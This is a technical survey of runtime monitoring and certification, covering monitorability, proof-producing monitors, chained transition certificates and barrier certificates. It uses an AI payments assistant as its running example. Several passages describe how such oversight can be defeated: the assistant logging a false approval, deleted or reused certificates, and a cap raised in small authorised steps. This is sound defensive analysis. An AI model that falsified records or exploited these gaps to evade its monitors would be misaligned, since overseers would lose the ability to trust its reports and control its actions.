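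A monitor can sometimes confirm an "always" rule from a finite run if it has a model of the system as well as the trace. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines the verdict by what an observer knows, so a rule is true if it holds on every run of the model that fits the observations. In one of Bollig's examples, a system repeats a routine step until either a harmless event or an error occurs, and after that only routine steps are possible. An observer who sees the harmless event can therefore confirm "no error ever". Similarly, if the bank permanently closed the payments assistant's access to the account, no later transfer would be possible. The monitor could then confirm "always within the cap", provided the cap had held until then and the closure was permanent, which no trace can establish.

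A model can also show that a violation will stay hidden. In some of Bollig's other examples the error is invisible, and the observer has to infer it from later events. In one system a visible signal always appears two steps after the error. In another the signal always appears, but there is no limit on how long it can take, and in a third nothing visible ever changes. The forged bank details are also an invisible error, since the firm may find out only when the real supplier complains, perhaps long after it has issued a certificate for "safe up to step $n$".

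### Rules that no monitor can decide

Building a monitor for "every request is eventually answered" is a waste of effort because no finite run can settle whether the rule holds. In 2006, Pnueli and Zaks introduced a concept that identifies such rules in advance. A rule is *non-monitorable* after a trace $u$ if no finite continuation of $u$ leads to a definite verdict. Bauer and colleagues call such a trace an *ugly prefix* and define a rule as *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. Other authors use stricter or looser definitions. Amjad and colleagues arrange the definitions in a hierarchy and describe what the word means as "a murky question".

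| Requirement | A rule that meets it | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finite trace gets a definite verdict | the launch rule (below) | every request is eventually answered |
| After every finite trace, a definite verdict is still possible | always within the cap | the launch rule |
| Every infinite run gets a definite verdict at some step | safe up to step $n$ | always within the cap |

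The launch rule is "if the assistant starts unattended, a person reviews its log again and again, forever". It adapts an example by Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*. If the assistant starts attended, the rule is satisfied at once. If it starts unattended, no verdict will ever come, because any finite record of reviews could continue with more reviews or with none. (Readers of this literature should watch the word "strong": Grosen and colleagues use it for the middle row, Amjad and colleagues for the bottom one.)

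Rules that a monitor can never decide are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable formulas from a survey of real specifications and built a monitor for each. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state, "undecided". So a monitor that reads only the trace could never reach a verdict on nearly half of these formulas as written.

A monitor often cannot reach a verdict from a finite run because the rule has no deadline. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, contrast "every request is eventually followed by a grant" with the same rule plus "within 5 time units". They require a monitor to catch either every violation or every satisfaction, and they give a test that an engineer can apply to the formula itself. The test counts the negations around each "until" that has no time limit. A monitor can catch all violations if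 the count is odd for every such "until", and all satisfactions if it is even for every one.

The three rules in the table show how the test works. "Eventually $p$" is shorthand for "true until $p$", and "always $p$" is shorthand for "not (true until not $p$)".

- "Eventually confirmed" has one "until" and no negation around it. Zero is even, so a monitor can catch every satisfaction.
- "Always within the cap" has one "until" inside one negation, so a monitor can catch every violation.
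- "Every request is eventually answered" becomes "not (true until (request and not (true until answer)))". The outer "until" is inside one negation and the inner one inside two. The counts disagree, so the formula passes neither test.

If the answer must come within five minutes, the inner "until" no longer counts. Only the outer one remains, inside one negation, so a monitor can catch every violation. The bad prefix is a request followed by more than five minutes without an answer.

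### Is "undecided" any use?

A monitor for "always safe" returns "undecided" until something has gone wrong. "Undecided" at step $n$ means that no bad prefix has occurred, so the run has been safe up to that step. This is still useful for a gate, which only has to check whether the next action would complete a bad prefix. For "every request is eventually answered", however, "undecided" carries no information.

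*The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, also by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, offers one remedy. It splits "undecided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false", depending on how the rule would come out if the run ended at the current step. In the table above, the rule about requests would be possibly false at steps 1 and 5, while a request is open, and possibly true otherwise. These verdicts are useful on a screen, but they are poor evidence about the rule because they depend on when one looks. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off steadily and a rule that it should be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict changes with every flash, although the light is working correctly. In the request example, it seems safer to read "possibly false" as "a request is open right now".

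*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) refines the scale differently, by grading how badly a run breaks a rule. Its monitor returns four three-valued answers, one for each degree of violation. If a drone has to remain stable for a whole mission but wobbles at take-off, an ordinary monitor reports a violation in the first minutes and gives no further information. The graded monitor can still distinguish a drone that wobbles only at the start from one that never settles.

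Deadlines are a better remedy where the rule allows them. Someone has to choose the limit, and an answer after six minutes then violates a five-minute rule even if the delay did no harm. But a firm that writes "eventually" usually has some limit in mind, and a deadline makes it explicit. Other rules are about timing to begin with. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s. Grosen and colleagues suggest that monitoring one rule, an eight-second wait before switching between X-ray and electron modes, might have saved lives.

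When a rule has time limits, a monitor can sometimes reach a verdict just because time has passed. Suppose a rule requires the bank to confirm a transfer within 10 minutes and nobody to dispute it within 20. If the confirmation comes at minute 3 and no dispute follows, the rule is undecided at minute 7 and satisfied at minute 22, though no new event has occurred. Grosen and colleagues' monitor also reports, with each "undecided", the shortest time after which a verdict is possible. For the five-minute rule, if a request has just arrived and no older one is open, the monitor can report that no verdict is possible for five minutes. They prove that a program can always calculate this time for rules written as deterministic timed automata (state machines with clocks and at most one possible next move). No program can always do so for nondeterministic ones, so how an engineer writes a rule matters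 as well as what it means.

The last remedy is to report a number along with the verdict. For the cap, the natural number is the smallest margin so far,

$$\rho_n = \min_{i \le n}\,(100 - m_i).$$

If $\rho_n \ge 0$, the run was within the cap up to step $n$, and the size of $\rho_n$ shows how close it came to the limit. On the day with three transfers, $\rho_5 = 25$ and $\rho_6 = -5$. At step 5, reporting 25 euros of headroom would have been more informative than reporting "undecided", but the next transfer was for 30 euros. The margin would have supported a claim about the next step only if the size of each transfer had been limited, for example to 20 euros.

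## Verdicts that carry a proof

A bug can make a monitor's answer wrong, whether it reports a margin or one of the three verdicts. In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues (2020) ran MonPoly, an established monitor, on random rules and traces and compared its answers with those of a monitor they had proved correct. MonPoly gave wrong answers for some rules about the largest or smallest value in a past period, because it mishandled values that had become too old to count. A payments monitor with a similar bug might accept an expired approval, and its verdict would look the same as a correct one.

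### Claim, witness and checker

A certificate guards against such bugs. It pairs a claim, such as "the transfer at step 3 broke the rule", with a *witness*, the evidence that the checker tests. This only helps if the checker is simpler than the program that found the witness, or at least easier to trust.

Computer scientists first developed the idea for ordinary programs. Normally a program takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$, and the user can't tell whether $y$ is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that also return a witness $w$. A checker accepts $(x, y, w)$ only if $w$ proves that $y$ is the correct output for $x$.

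One of their examples is a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. If they can, the witness is the colouring. If they can't, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of links, since colours can't alternate all the way around such a loop. Either way, the checker only has to go through a list of links.

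The user has to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but not why every uncolourable network contains such a loop, or how the program found it. If the checker rejects a result, the output or the witness is wrong, and the user discards both. A bug in the program can therefore leave the user without an answer, but it can't make the checker accept a wrong one. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues point out in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that the user has to trust only the checker.

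In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula applied a similar idea to software from untrusted sources. The host computer publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read, and the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The host works out from the code what needs proving, checks the proof, and then runs the program without further checks. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried this on network traffic filters, and checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy, because the host checked the proof against the code it received.

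The main practical difficulty for Necula and Lee was generating the proofs, since a proof about a program has to cover every possible run. A monitor's proof is easier to generate because it only has to cover one recorded trace.

### How Explanator2 proves a verdict

*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, 2023) presents Explanator2, a monitor that outputs a proof with every verdict. Like Francalanza and Cini's work, it uses proofs about a single trace. Francalanza and Cini had observed that even when a monitor returns the trace with its verdict, the engineer still has to work out which part of the rule failed.

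Explanator2 reads rules in metric temporal logic, which is temporal logic with time limits. Two of its operators matter here:

- "$\text{once}_{[0,2]}\,A$" holds at a step if $A$ holds at that step or held at an earlier one, at most two time units before.
- "$L\ \text{since}_{[0,2]}\,A$" holds if there is such a step and $L$ has held at every step after it, up to and including the present one.

Rules can also refer to future steps, but only up to a deadline, so the monitor can decide after a finite wait whether a rule holds at a given step.

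The proof system has two kinds of statement. The statement $i \vdash^+ \varphi$ means that there is a proof that $\varphi$ holds at step $i$, and $i \vdash^- \varphi$ means that there is a proof that it fails there. Each operator has separate rules for the two kinds. Proving that "$A$ and $B$" holds requires a proof of each part, but proving that it fails requires only a proof that one part fails. Proving that "$\text{once}_{[0,2]}\,A$" holds requires a proof that $A$ holds at one step in the time window, but proving that it fails requires a proof that $A$ fails at every step in the window.

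Lima and colleagues prove, with Isabelle checking the proof, that for every trace, every rule $\varphi$ and every step $i$,

$$i \vdash^+ \varphi \iff i \models \varphi \qquad\text{and}\qquad i \vdash^- \varphi \iff i \not\models \varphi,$$

where $i \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ really does hold at step $i$ of the trace. Read from left to right, the theorem is soundness, meaning that a wrong verdict has no proof. Read from right to left, it is completeness, meaning that every correct verdict has one.

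### Two proofs of one violation

Suppose the firm requires an approval at most two minutes before each transfer. One afternoon the monitor records this trace:

| Step | Minute | Event | Approver logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approval | yes |
| 1 | 3 | assistant opens the bill | yes |
| 2 | 4 | assistant reads an email | yes |
| 3 | 5 | transfer | no |

With $T$ for a transfer and $A$ for an approval, the rule is $T \to \text{once}_{[0,2]}\,A$. The transfer goes out at minute 5, so the window starts at minute 3 and contains steps 1, 2 and 3. The approval at minute 0 is too old. If $\pi_i$ is the set of facts recorded at step $i$, the full proof that the rule fails at step 3 is

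$$\dfrac{\dfrac{T\in\pi_3}{3\vdash^+T}\qquad\dfrac{\dfrac{A\notin\pi_1}{1\vdash^-A}\quad\dfrac{A\notin\pi_2}{2\vdash^-A}\quad\dfrac{A\notin\pi_3}{3\vdash^-A}}{3\vdash^-\text{once}_{[0,2]}\,A}}{3\vdash^-\ T\to\text{once}_{[0,2]}\,A}$$

Each horizontal line is one use of a proof rule, with the reasons above it and the conclusion below. An implication fails if its left side holds and its right side fails, so the bottom line needs two reasons. The reason on the left is that the trace contains a transfer at step 3, and the reason on the right is that it contains no approval at step 1, 2 or 3.

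The checker tests each line of the tree. At the top, it looks up the trace. At the line for "once", it uses the recorded times to work out which steps lie in the window and compares them with the steps in the proof. If a buggy monitor had skipped step 2, the checker would reject the proof, since there might have been an approval at that step.

The size of a proof is the number of rule uses, here 6. No other proof of this violation exists, because at each point only one proof rule applies. That changes if the firm tightens its rule so that an approval lapses when the approver logs out. With $L$ for "the approver is logged in", the new rule is $T \to (L\ \text{since}_{[0,2]}\,A)$. The old argument still works, because "since" fails if there is no approval anywhere in the window, and this proof also has size 6. But "since" can also fail because $L$ fails at some step and there has been no approval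 from that step on:

$$\dfrac{\dfrac{T\in\pi_3}{3\vdash^+T}\qquad\dfrac{\dfrac{L\notin\pi_3}{3\vdash^-L}\quad\dfrac{A\notin\pi_3}{3\vdash^-A}}{3\vdash^-\,L\ \text{since}_{[0,2]}\,A}}{3\vdash^-\ T\to(L\ \text{since}_{[0,2]}\,A)}$$

This proof has size 5. The approver is logged out at step 3, so any earlier approval has lapsed, and there is no new one at step 3. The proof therefore doesn't need steps 1 and 2.

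Explanator2 would output the second proof, because it always looks for a smallest one. It builds a smallest proof for a rule from smallest proofs for the rule's parts. For "since", it keeps the proofs that could still be useful, sorted by size. When a new proof enters the time window, the monitor can delete every larger proof that entered earlier, because those will leave the window sooner. It has to keep all proofs about steps that have not entered the window yet, because any of them might be needed later. If "since" fails, at most three candidates remain, and the monitor picks the smallest.

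Lima and colleagues prefer small proofs because they tend to be easier to understand. In this example, though, the larger proof seems more useful to the firm. Someone who reads only the smaller one may conclude that the approver should stay logged in. The transfer would have broken the rule even if the approver had done so, because the approval was five minutes old.

The monitor is about 4,000 lines of unverified code. Lima and colleagues wrote the checker in Isabelle, proved it correct there, and had Isabelle generate an executable program from it. That program has 6,900 lines, including a second checker that tests whether a proof is as small as possible. It is longer than the monitor whose output it checks, so the reason to trust it is the Isabelle proof rather than its length.

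### Account numbers and other data

In Explanator2's logic, a transfer either happens at a step or doesn't. A rule can't require that the money go to the account the approver approved. WhyMon, which Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel present in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, adds data to events, and "for all" and "there exists" to rules. The firm can now write

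$$\forall x.\ \text{transfer}(x) \to \text{once}_{[0,2]}\,\text{approval}(x),$$

where $x$ is an account number.

In the forged bank details example, the stranger's account is enough to prove that the rule fails. The proof looks like the first tree above with that account number filled in, plus one line for the "for all" quantifier.

Proving that the rule holds at some step is harder, because the proof has to cover all of the infinitely many possible values of $x$. Lima and colleagues noticed that values that appear in neither the rule nor the relevant part of the trace are interchangeable, so the same proof works for all of them. If the trace mentions two accounts, three smaller proofs are enough, one for each account and one for everything else. A single proof may not cover all the unmentioned values if the rule compares two variables, because two unmentioned values may be equal or different.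 WhyMon therefore excludes such comparisons.

The same device proves that something does not exist. In one example, a manager must approve a file at most seven days before its publication. Charlie publishes file 152 on day 10, but its only approval dates from day 0. A single smaller proof covers every possible manager, since nobody approved the file within those seven days.

### What the proofs cost

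Lima and colleagues compared Explanator2 with five monitors that give verdicts without proofs, using a random trace of 100,000 events. Explanator2 was about as fast as most of them on rules about the past, but slightly slower on rules that also look ahead. It used more memory in both cases because a proof can contain the entire trace.

WhyMon's proofs take much longer to produce. On about 5 million steps of records from a Nokia data-collection project, WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds to check that data deleted from one database also disappeared from another within a minute, while MonPoly took 1 minute and 10 seconds. *WHYMON*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, describes a later test in which the tool needed 48 minutes to process 51 minutes of login records, so it only just kept up.

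There is less evidence about how much computation checking takes. Lima and colleagues say that turning on the checker slows Explanator2 down, because the verified code is rather inefficient, but they don't report by how much. The algorithm behind the second checker, which looks for smaller proofs, ran past a limit of 200 seconds even on the shortest rules. They give no separate figure for WhyMon. So the idea that checking an answer takes less computation than finding it, which helped to start the field, remains untested for these two monitors. The two monitors clearly do offer a verdict that doesn't depend on 4,000 lines of unverified code.

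To save time, Lima and colleagues suggest running a fast monitor such as MonPoly on large traces and using WhyMon only on fragments. This is a sensible way to explain alarms, but it is less suited to certifying that a run was safe, because if the fast monitor misses a violation, nobody will pass that fragment to WhyMon. WhyMon's "light" mode has a similar limitation. It keeps only the proofs that a rule fails and omits the proofs that it holds, so it can't give a firm a certificate for its harmless transfers.

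### Verifying the monitor instead

One could also prove the monitor itself correct once and for all. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues did this for VeriMon, a simplified version of MonPoly, with about 3,000 lines of Isabelle definitions and proofs. VeriMon reports the steps and data values for which a rule holds. They proved that each reported match is correct however the trace continues, and that VeriMon eventually reports every match that is certain.

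VeriMon processed roughly 4,000 events per second on a test rule, against 23,000 for MonPoly. Basin and colleagues later added optimisations and a richer rule language in VeriMon+, which outperforms MonPoly on some rules that match up several kinds of event. But they had to prove every optimisation correct, and their Isabelle code came to roughly 15,000 lines. With certificates, programmers can rewrite the monitor without changing the checker, as long as the proofs keep the same format.

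The two routes leave different things in the *trusted base*, which is everything that has to work correctly for the verdict to be reliable.

| | VeriMon | WhyMon with its checker |
|---|---|---|
| What the Isabelle proof covers | the monitoring algorithm | the checker |
| Unverified code in the trusted base | the programs that read in the rule and the log, and about 130 lines of connecting code | the programs that read in the rule and the log, and the code that passes them to the checker |
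| Tools in the trusted base | Isabelle and its code generator, the compiler, the hardware | the same |
| Effect of a bug in the monitoring algorithm | the proof excludes such bugs | the checker rejects the proof, and the user has no reliable verdict |

VeriMon and WhyMon have similar trusted bases. Both rely on an unverified program to read in the log, so if it misread 11:05 as 11:03, either could certify an expired approval. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) verifies WhyMon's checker but not its monitor. VeriMon's advantage is that its users never lose a verdict to a bug in the algorithm.

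Certificates have an advantage when one party runs the monitor and another relies on the result. Suppose the vendor of the payments assistant does the monitoring. If the vendor says it used VeriMon, the firm has to trust that claim or rerun VeriMon on the same trace. If the vendor sends proofs, the firm can check them with its own copy of the checker, whichever monitor produced them. The firm still needs the trace to do this, so the proofs save it work only if checking is faster than monitoring.

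### What the checker takes as given

The checker receives a rule, a trace and a proof, but it tests only the proof, so a valid proof can support a useless verdict. At step 2 of the example, the rule $T \to \text{once}_{[0,2]}\,A$ holds because there is no transfer, and the proof has two lines. If the bank's software started to record transfers under another name, the monitor would produce a valid proof of this kind at every step, whatever the assistant did.

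A person who read a few of these proofs would probably notice the problem. Lima and colleagues found a similar one when they wrote a rule to detect stolen accounts from login records. A draft of the rule included the condition that all of a user's login attempts at a given step came from a certain country. WhyMon's proofs showed that this condition held at many steps only because the user had made no attempts, so the researchers corrected the rule. The checker could not have found the mistake, because the proofs were valid.

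The checker also cannot detect a false trace. If the assistant logged a false approval at minute 4, the monitor proves that the rule holds at step 3, and the checker correctly accepts the proof because the log contains an approval.

Proof-carrying code doesn't have this problem, because the host checks the same code that it will run. A monitor's checker, by contrast, reads a record of events, and anyone who changes the record also changes what the proof is about. A digital signature can reveal that someone altered the record afterwards, but it can't reveal that the assistant's entry was false when it was written.

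## From one certified transition to a certified run

If a gate certifies each of the payments assistant's thousand transfers, the firm has a thousand certificates. Whether the firm can combine them into one claim about the whole run depends on what each certificate contains.

### What a transition certificate contains

A transition certificate needs five parts. For the 35-euro transfer in the first example, they are:

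| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Earlier state | $(40, 1, 0)$: 40 euros sent, one unused approval, no unapproved transfer |
| Action | transfer of 35 euros |
| Later state | $(75, 0, 0)$ |
| Rule and version | daily cap of 100 euros with separate approvals, version 1 |
| Evidence | the approver's sign-off for this transfer |

The certificate also has to bind these parts together, so that the checker rejects it if anyone swaps one of them. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) does this for AI agents that keep memories and beliefs over long periods. The system computes a separate digest, a short fingerprint that is in practice unique to that data, for the earlier state, the later state, and the proposed change with its evidence. A trusted service then signs the three digests together. A certificate for a single change is 1,407 bytes, and the program typically checks it in about 6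 milliseconds.

The later state alone would not be enough to certify a transition. Suppose two parties each submit an identical copy of an agent's state as its legitimate successor, but only one of them has the authority to do so. He and Yu prove that any test based only on the submitted state must give both submissions the same result.

They bind the rule by storing its name, version and digest in the earlier state, so the digest of that state covers the rule too. If someone later amends the rule, the verdicts on old steps stay the same. (He and Yu specify this lookup, but their program does not implement it and uses whatever rule the caller supplies.)

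### The passport example

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, define an *acceptance certificate* for single steps and work through a complete small case. An AI assistant helps a woman called Oma renew her passport and wants to mark her draft, $d_0$, as ready. The gate makes five checks:

1. **Validity.** The message "$d_0$ is ready" has one definite meaning, and the accepted facts, the sources and the assistant's current context all support it.
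2. **Required claims.** A reliable message supports every claim the task needs at this point, which here is again that $d_0$ is ready.
3. **Current witnesses.** The trace contains the evidence that the step cites, and no later event has made that evidence out of date. The evidence is Oma's choice of a UK renewal, a picture check, a form check and her confirmation.
4. **Authority.** Oma has confirmed $d_0$ itself.
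5. **Actuation.** The later state is what the recorded action produces, and the specification permits that action.

All five checks pass, so the gate accepts the step. Oma then edits the form, which creates a new draft, $d_1$. The assistant proposes to mark $d_1$ as ready and cites the same evidence as before. The old form check is still true of $d_0$, but the edit has made it stale, and Oma has not confirmed $d_1$. Only the actuation check passes, so the gate rejects the step.

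Alglave and Cousot's event record has 13 fields, including the actor, the evidence and the time, but no field for the rule or its version. Their framework treats the specification as fixed. A firm that expects to change its rules would need to add something like He and Yu's reference to the current rule.

### The induction

Let $c_k$ be the certificate for step $k$. It establishes that the action $t_k$ takes the state $s_k$ to $s_{k+1}$, and that $s_{k+1}$ lies in the safe region $R$. But it takes $s_k$ as given. From the certificate for the 35-euro transfer, a checker can confirm that $40 + 35 = 75$, but not that 40 was the right total to start from. That has to come from the certificate before it. A certified run therefore needs three things:

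- The start is safe: $s_0 \in R$.
- Each step ends safely: for every $k < n$, the checker accepts $c_k$, so $s_{k+1} \in R$.
- The certificates meet: $c_{k+1}$ begins in the state where $c_k$ ended.

We can show by induction that every recorded state from $s_0$ to $s_n$ was safe. The run starts in $s_0$, which is safe. If the run has reached $s_k$, then $c_k$ begins there and establishes that the run went on to $s_{k+1}$, which is also safe.

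Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, writes this structure in the proof assistant Lean. A certificate for a run is a list of certificates for single actions, together with a proof that each begins in the state where the previous one ended. Lean rejects the list if any proof is missing. The result covers only declared conditions. In a file-system test, a gate of this kind blocked 12 of 18 unsafe actions that the experimenters had inserted. Five of the six it let through were deletions within the declared limit, and the sixth broke a condition that nobody had declared for that tool.

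It is also not enough for each certificate to start from the state where the previous one ended. He and Yu generated 240 invalid transitions of ten kinds. A simple checker that tested identity, digests and signatures, but not whether the change was allowed, accepted 80% of them. Their full checker rejected all 240, although the test cases came from the same specification as the checker.

Alglave and Cousot prove that a gate enforces its policy over a whole run under three assumptions: the gate accepts only steps that pass the checks, the policy allows every step that passes them, and the records match what each component did. Their theorem covers only actions that the system controls. For a claim about states, every other step must also keep the state inside the safe region. The midnight reset does this because it sets the total to zero. But if the cap covered the whole bank account, a clerk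 could bypass the gate and push the total over 100 euros by paying a bill by hand.

Some certificates are statistical, so each has a small chance of being wrong. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) bounds the risk for a whole run by the sum of the risks of its parts. If each transfer has a 0.1% risk, the bound is 10% for a hundred transfers and a useless 100% for a thousand. The true risk may be much lower, because the sum counts a run twice if two parts fail in it. The paper tightens the bound by measuring how often failures coincide.

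### How a chain breaks

The checker can detect a missing certificate only if the certificates on either side don't match. If someone deletes the certificate for the 35-euro transfer, a certificate that ends at 40 euros is followed by one that begins at 75, so the checker rejects the chain. But the payments state returns to $(0, 0, 0)$ every midnight if no approval is left over, so Monday's last certificate also fits Wednesday's first. Suppose the assistant sent 300 euros on Tuesday, with an approval for each transfer. The transfers above the cap have no valid certificates, but if someone leaves all of Tuesday out, the chain still passes.

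A step number in the state would expose the missing day. He and Yu number every transition and keep the history of events in the state. They point out that restoring a backup can also create a gap. If an agent crashes at step 60 and restarts from a backup made at step 50, a fresh certificate for the restored state doesn't bring back the ten lost steps. The agent has to replay them before it regains its authority to act.

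In the passport example, the evidence from a form check becomes stale if an edit follows it. Anyone who can swap the two events in the record can make that evidence look current. An old certificate can also be reused when a state recurs. Suppose that on both Monday and Tuesday the assistant has sent 40 euros and has no unused approval. Monday's certificate for the next approval, from $(40, 0, 0)$ to $(40, 1, 0)$, also matches Tuesday's state, so reusing it would supply an approval that nobody gave. *PACE* (2026), a system that controls agents' tool calls, prevents this reuse by accepting each certificate at most once.

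Suppose the firm raises the cap from 100 to 200 euros and the assistant then sends 150 in a day. Every certificate is valid under the rule in force at the time, and the certificates meet. But the induction used one safe region $R$. If each step has its own region $R_k$, the induction shows only that each state was safe under the rule in force at that step, and the claim that the assistant never sends more than 100 euros in a day is false. Koomullil's published sketch has this weakness, because each certificate carries its own conditions and the test for whether certificates meet compares only states.

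He and Yu prove that a fixed set of commitments survives the whole run if every version of the policy protects it. They add that this doesn't show resistance to gradual weakening, because the proof assumes that every version protects the commitments. A firm could raise its cap by ten euros a week, with proper authority each time, without ever breaking the chain.

### Safe now and certain to crash

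A chain with none of these faults still covers only the states in it. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 11 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². A state is unsafe only if the car has reached the wall and is still moving, so the car's current state is safe. Stopping takes $10/4 = 2.5$ seconds at an average speed of 5 m/s, so the car needs 12.5 m and has only 11 m. Even if it brakes at once, it will hit the wall after about 1.6 seconds, at about 3.5 m/s. A monitor that certifies the state every 0.1 seconds could issue 16 more correct certificates before the crash.

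In general, a car with speed $v$ and braking $b$ takes $v/b$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$. It can stop in time only if its distance $d$ from the wall satisfies

$$d \ \ge\ \frac{v}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{b} = \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) calls a state *forbidden* if the car has already broken the rule, and *inadmissible* if the car has not yet broken it but can no longer avoid doing so. At 11 m the car's state is inadmissible.

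An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside, given the assumed dynamics and controller. The safe region is not invariant, because the car at 11 m will leave it. The set of states with $d \ge v^2/(2b)$ is invariant if the car brakes fully. Both sides of the inequality then shrink at the same rate, $v$ metres per second, so if the inequality holds at the start, it holds until the car stops.

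To do anything other than brake, the car needs more room. Suppose its controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² in between. In the worst case it accelerates for the whole cycle. It covers $10 \times 0.1 + \tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 1.01$ m and reaches 10.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another $10.2^2/8 \approx 13.0$ m, so the car needs about 14.0 m in total. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives the general condition for maximum acceleration $A$ and control cycle $\varepsilon$, which can be rearranged as

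$$d \ >\ v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the distance covered during the cycle, and the last is the stopping distance from the speed reached by then. The paper uses the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it accelerates only when this condition holds. The proof treats $A$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ as symbols, so it covers all their values.

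| Distance from the wall at 10 m/s | In the safe region | In the invariant set | What the controller can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m | yes | no | nothing that prevents the crash |
| 13 m | yes | yes | brake now |
| 15 m | yes | yes | accelerate for one more cycle |

The distances depend on the wall staying still. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) extends the formula to obstacles that approach at up to a known speed. If a pedestrian walks towards the car at 1 m/s, the car would need another 2.65 m, the distance the pedestrian covers before the car stops.

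### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function that proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024), in *Closure Certificates*, state three conditions on such a function $B$:

$$\begin{aligned} B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every initial state } x,\\ B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } x,\\ B(x) \le 0 &\Rightarrow B(x') \le 0 && \text{for every state } x \text{ and every possible next state } x'. \end{aligned}$$

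So the system starts on one side of the line $B = 0$, the unsafe states are on the other, and no step crosses over. The control barrier functions described earlier have the opposite sign, so they are positive on the safe side. The proof is an induction like the one for certified runs, but the third condition covers every state on the safe side, including states that no run has visited yet.

For a small example, put the car on a track of numbered squares. Its speed $v$ is the number of squares it moves per step, and $d$ is the number of free squares before the wall. In each step the car lowers its speed by 1, unless it has already stopped, and then moves. From speed 3 it moves two squares, then one, then none, so it needs three. From speed $v$ it needs $v(v-1)/2$. Let

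$$B(d, v) = \frac{v(v-1)}{2} - d,$$

and let the car start with three free squares at speed 3.

| Step | Free squares $d$ | Speed $v$ | $B(d, v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, $B = 0$, which the first condition allows. In a crash the car overshoots, so $d$ is negative and $B$ is positive. Each braking step lowers both $v(v-1)/2$ and $d$ by $v - 1$, so $B$ stays at 0 and the car never hits the wall. With only two free squares at the start, $B$ would be 1, and the car would hit the wall on its second step.

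Finding a suitable $B$ is usually the hard part. In an example by Murali and colleagues, states 1, 3 and 5 are initial, states 2 and 4 are unsafe, and every initial state leads straight to state 0, where the system stays. The system is safe, but no quadratic function can be a barrier certificate for it, because the function would have to change sign too many times between 1 and 5. Failing to find a barrier of a certain form therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe. When engineers learn $B$ from data, the three conditions also need separate checks, some of them while the system runs.

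### The viability kernel

The barrier in the example assumes that the car always brakes. If the controller can choose its actions, the *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which it can keep the system in the safe region forever. For the car and the wall, this is the set with $d \ge v^2/(2b)$, because braking prevents a collision from every state in the set and no choice of actions does so from any other state.

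*Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) proves that a program can find the kernel by elimination when there are finitely many states. The program starts with the whole safe region and deletes every state in which no action is certain to keep the system among the remaining states. It repeats this until nothing changes.

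Suppose the car on the track can now lower its speed by 1, keep it, or raise it by 1, up to speed 3. With zero to three free squares, there are 16 safe states.

1. The first round deletes $(0, 2)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(1, 3)$, written as (free squares, speed), because the car hits the wall in the next step even if it brakes.
2. The second round deletes $(2, 3)$, because braking leads to $(0, 2)$, which is already gone, and the other actions lead to a crash.
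3. The third round deletes nothing.

The 12 remaining states are exactly those with $B \le 0$.

For complex systems, the exact kernel is often too hard to compute. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) instead looks for a smaller invariant set with a known controller. Every such set within the safe region lies inside the kernel, so the method may exclude some states that a better controller could keep safe, but it never includes a state that no controller could keep safe. Approximating the kernel on a grid is riskier because, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), the usual grid methods can classify unsafe states as safe.

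### Claims about the past and the future

A certificate that a step ended in the safe region supports the claim that the car had not hit the wall by then. If it also certifies that the step ended in an invariant set, it supports the claim that the car will never hit the wall, provided that the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the wall stays put and the controller brakes when it has to. The certificate does not show that these conditions hold for the real car, but other monitors can help to check them.

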